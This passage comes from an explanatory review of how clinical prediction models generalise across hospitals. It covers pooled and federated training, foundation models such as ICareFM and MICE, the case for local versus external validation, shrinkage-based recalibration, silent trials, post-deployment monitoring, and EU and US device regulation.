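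Burkhart and colleagues studied 122,251 intensive care stays in three American health systems and found that data from elsewhere were most useful when a hospital had few patients of its own. At the University of Chicago, pooling the data from all three systems gave the model more than five times as many patients to train on but raised the average AUC only from 0.801 to 0.805.

Londschien and colleagues measured the value of outside data as the number of local patients that would be equally useful. For five of their six main databases, the outside data were worth roughly 1,500 to 15,000 local patients, and added nothing once a hospital had 10,000 to 50,000 of its own. For the Chinese children's hospital, they were worth only about 100 local patients for predicting blood levels of lactate or creatinine. This is unsurprising, since most of the training patients were adults, but it shows that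 even a very large dataset can be nearly useless for a clinic whose patients differ from those in the data.

Privacy rules often stop hospitals in different countries from pooling records. In federated learning, each hospital trains a copy of the model on its own patients and sends only the weights to a central server, which averages them and sends the average back. Burkhart and colleagues found that five to ten rounds of this were enough. The federated model's AUC was 0.010 to 0.024 lower than that of the same model trained on pooled records, and no better than that of a model trained on all of a hospital's own data.

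### Do foundation models travel better?

Several teams claim that their foundation models generalise better than other models. *A Foundation Model for Intensive Care* presents ICareFM, which was trained on 650,000 stays in the United States, Europe and China, and reports that it outperformed conventional models at hospitals outside its training data. According to Londschien and colleagues, who share several members with the ICareFM team, ICareFM performed as well at a new hospital as a model trained on several thousand local patients, and their own much simpler tree models did similarly well. They also cite the ICareFM team's scaling rule, that quadrupling the outside data improves performance about as much as doubling the local data.

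Burkhart's team built a model that learns to predict the next event in a patient's record. Its AUC fell by an average of 0.025 in a new health system, compared with 0.079 for a conventional tree model. But the team appears to have fitted the last step, from the model's output to each outcome, on the new system's own patients. If so, part of the difference comes from local patient data that the tree model didn't have.

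In *A Multimodal Foundation Model to Enhance Generalizability and Data Efficiency*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) present MICE, a cancer model that combines microscope slides, clinical reports and gene data. They pretrained it on 10,191 patients with 30 types of cancer from the public TCGA collection. In three outside cohorts totalling 1,608 patients with head and neck, stomach or bowel cancer, its C-index averaged 0.699 over ten tasks, 0.058 to 0.088 higher than the models it was compared with.

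In that test, Zhou and colleagues retuned MICE on four fifths of each cohort and tested it on the remaining fifth, five times over, so the model was not frozen and had always learned from patients in the test cohort. Half of the ten tasks also use the same 726 patients with different endpoints. The result shows that MICE is a good starting point for a hospital that has several hundred patients with known outcomes, but not how well it would do in a hospital with no data. MICE matched its rivals with half as many patients for retuning, which is valuable where outcomes take years to collect. Jagd, DeVries and Winther, in *Towards Self-Supervised Foundation Models for Critical Care Time Series*, also found the clearest advantage after local retuning, when local data were scarce.

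### Should local tests replace outside tests?

Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) argue that testing a model elsewhere can seem unnecessary if every clinic needs local data anyway. Their short letter, *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation*, restates the case of *All models are local*. They also argue that researchers choose outside datasets for their availability, not because the data represent the clinics that will use the model.

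Many models also use information about how a hospital works, such as which tests doctors order. Youssef and colleagues say that a model predicting readmission equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai should arouse suspicion, because the patients and the care differ so much. They note that after criticism of a widely used American sepsis model, its developer, Epic, announced it would tune the model to each hospital.

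The most serious objection is that small clinics have few events. When Riley and colleagues tested QRISK2 in general practices, the C-index varied widely among practices with few events. A small practice that relied on its own test could, by chance, reject a good model or trust a bad one.

Outside tests can solve part of this problem, because they show how much a model's calibration usually varies. For the thrombosis model tested in 12 studies, the average calibration was right and τ was about 0.42 on the logarithmic scale. The best estimate for one clinic is then its own log O/E ratio multiplied by

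τ² ÷ (τ² + 1/events)

Suppose a clinic had 20 clots when the model predicted 40. Its own ratio is 0.5, the multiplier is 0.78, and the combined estimate is 0.58, so the clinic should multiply the model's predictions by 0.58 instead of halving them. Even six local events are about as informative as the average of all other clinics. If the model's calibration varied less between clinics, the clinic would need more events before its own figures deserved as much weight. Estimating τ requires the tests at other clinics.

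Local tests also can't show how a model will perform elsewhere. A company deciding where to sell a model, or a panel writing a national guideline, has to judge how it will perform in clinics that have not yet used it. *Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications* sensibly argues that a model for one hospital needs tests on that hospital's later patients, while tests across institutions matter most for a model that others will use. *From bedside to bench*, another 2026 paper, agrees with Youssef's team that no tool is ever fully validated, but concludes that researchers should repeat external validation rather than drop it.

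Without outside tests, a hospital choosing between five models would also have no evidence to guide its choice before it spends a year testing one. Local results would be more useful if hospitals published them using the same definitions, because together they would form a multi-site evaluation.

### What a clinic can check before use

A clinic can do the first checks without outcome data. It can confirm that every input is available, in the right units, when a doctor needs the prediction. It can then run the model on past patients and compare the mean and spread of their scores with the developers' figures. If the spread is narrower, the C-index will probably be lower.

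If the clinic has data on past outcomes, it can calculate the O/E ratio, draw a calibration plot and recalibrate the model if necessary. With enough data, it can also train a simple model of its own for comparison. In the 2023 experiment, a sepsis model seemed to transfer well, with an AUC of 0.749 on the American database where it was trained and 0.769 on another, but a model trained on the second database reached 0.824 there.

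The next step is a silent trial, in which the model runs on current patients but nobody treating them sees its predictions. This can reveal problems that don't show up in old records, such as a laboratory result that reaches the computer six hours too late. Youssef and colleagues suggest tuning the model on data from the silent trial. The clinic should then check the tuned version on later patients, since the silent trial data have been used for training.

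### What it should watch afterwards

Once doctors use the model, a clinic can track the share of missing inputs and the average predicted risk every month. A sudden jump in either often means that a machine or a form has changed. The O/E ratio takes longer to measure but is more important, and the C-index can't replace it, as the EuroSCORE example showed. With 25 expected events in a quarter, chance alone will move a perfect model's ratio between about 0.6 and 1.4. Detecting a true change of 20% takes about 100 events. A clinic using a five-year recurrence test would have to wait five years for a complete check, so it should also ask the developers for predicted risks at one and two years.

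Monitoring becomes harder once the model changes treatment. In the earlier example, doctors gave the highest-risk group in the invented cohort a drug that halved the risk, which made the correct model A seem to overpredict. Recalibrating its baseline and slope to these outcomes would lower the group's predicted risk from 40% to about 23%. Doctors who treat only patients with a predicted risk above 30% would then stop treating the group, and the number of patients who have the event would rise back to 40. Before adjusting the model, a clinic therefore has to record which patients were treated because of it. The silent trial is valuable partly because it is the last chance to compare predictions with outcomes that the model has not influenced.

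The law puts most of the duty to monitor on manufacturers. European Union rules require them to keep collecting evidence on a medical device's performance after sale. Anyone who changes a device enough to affect its compliance takes on the manufacturer's duties, so a hospital should ask before it recalibrates a model it has bought. In the United States, a law passed at the end of 2022 lets the Food and Drug Administration approve a plan for future changes to a device in advance. The company can then update its model within that plan without a new application.
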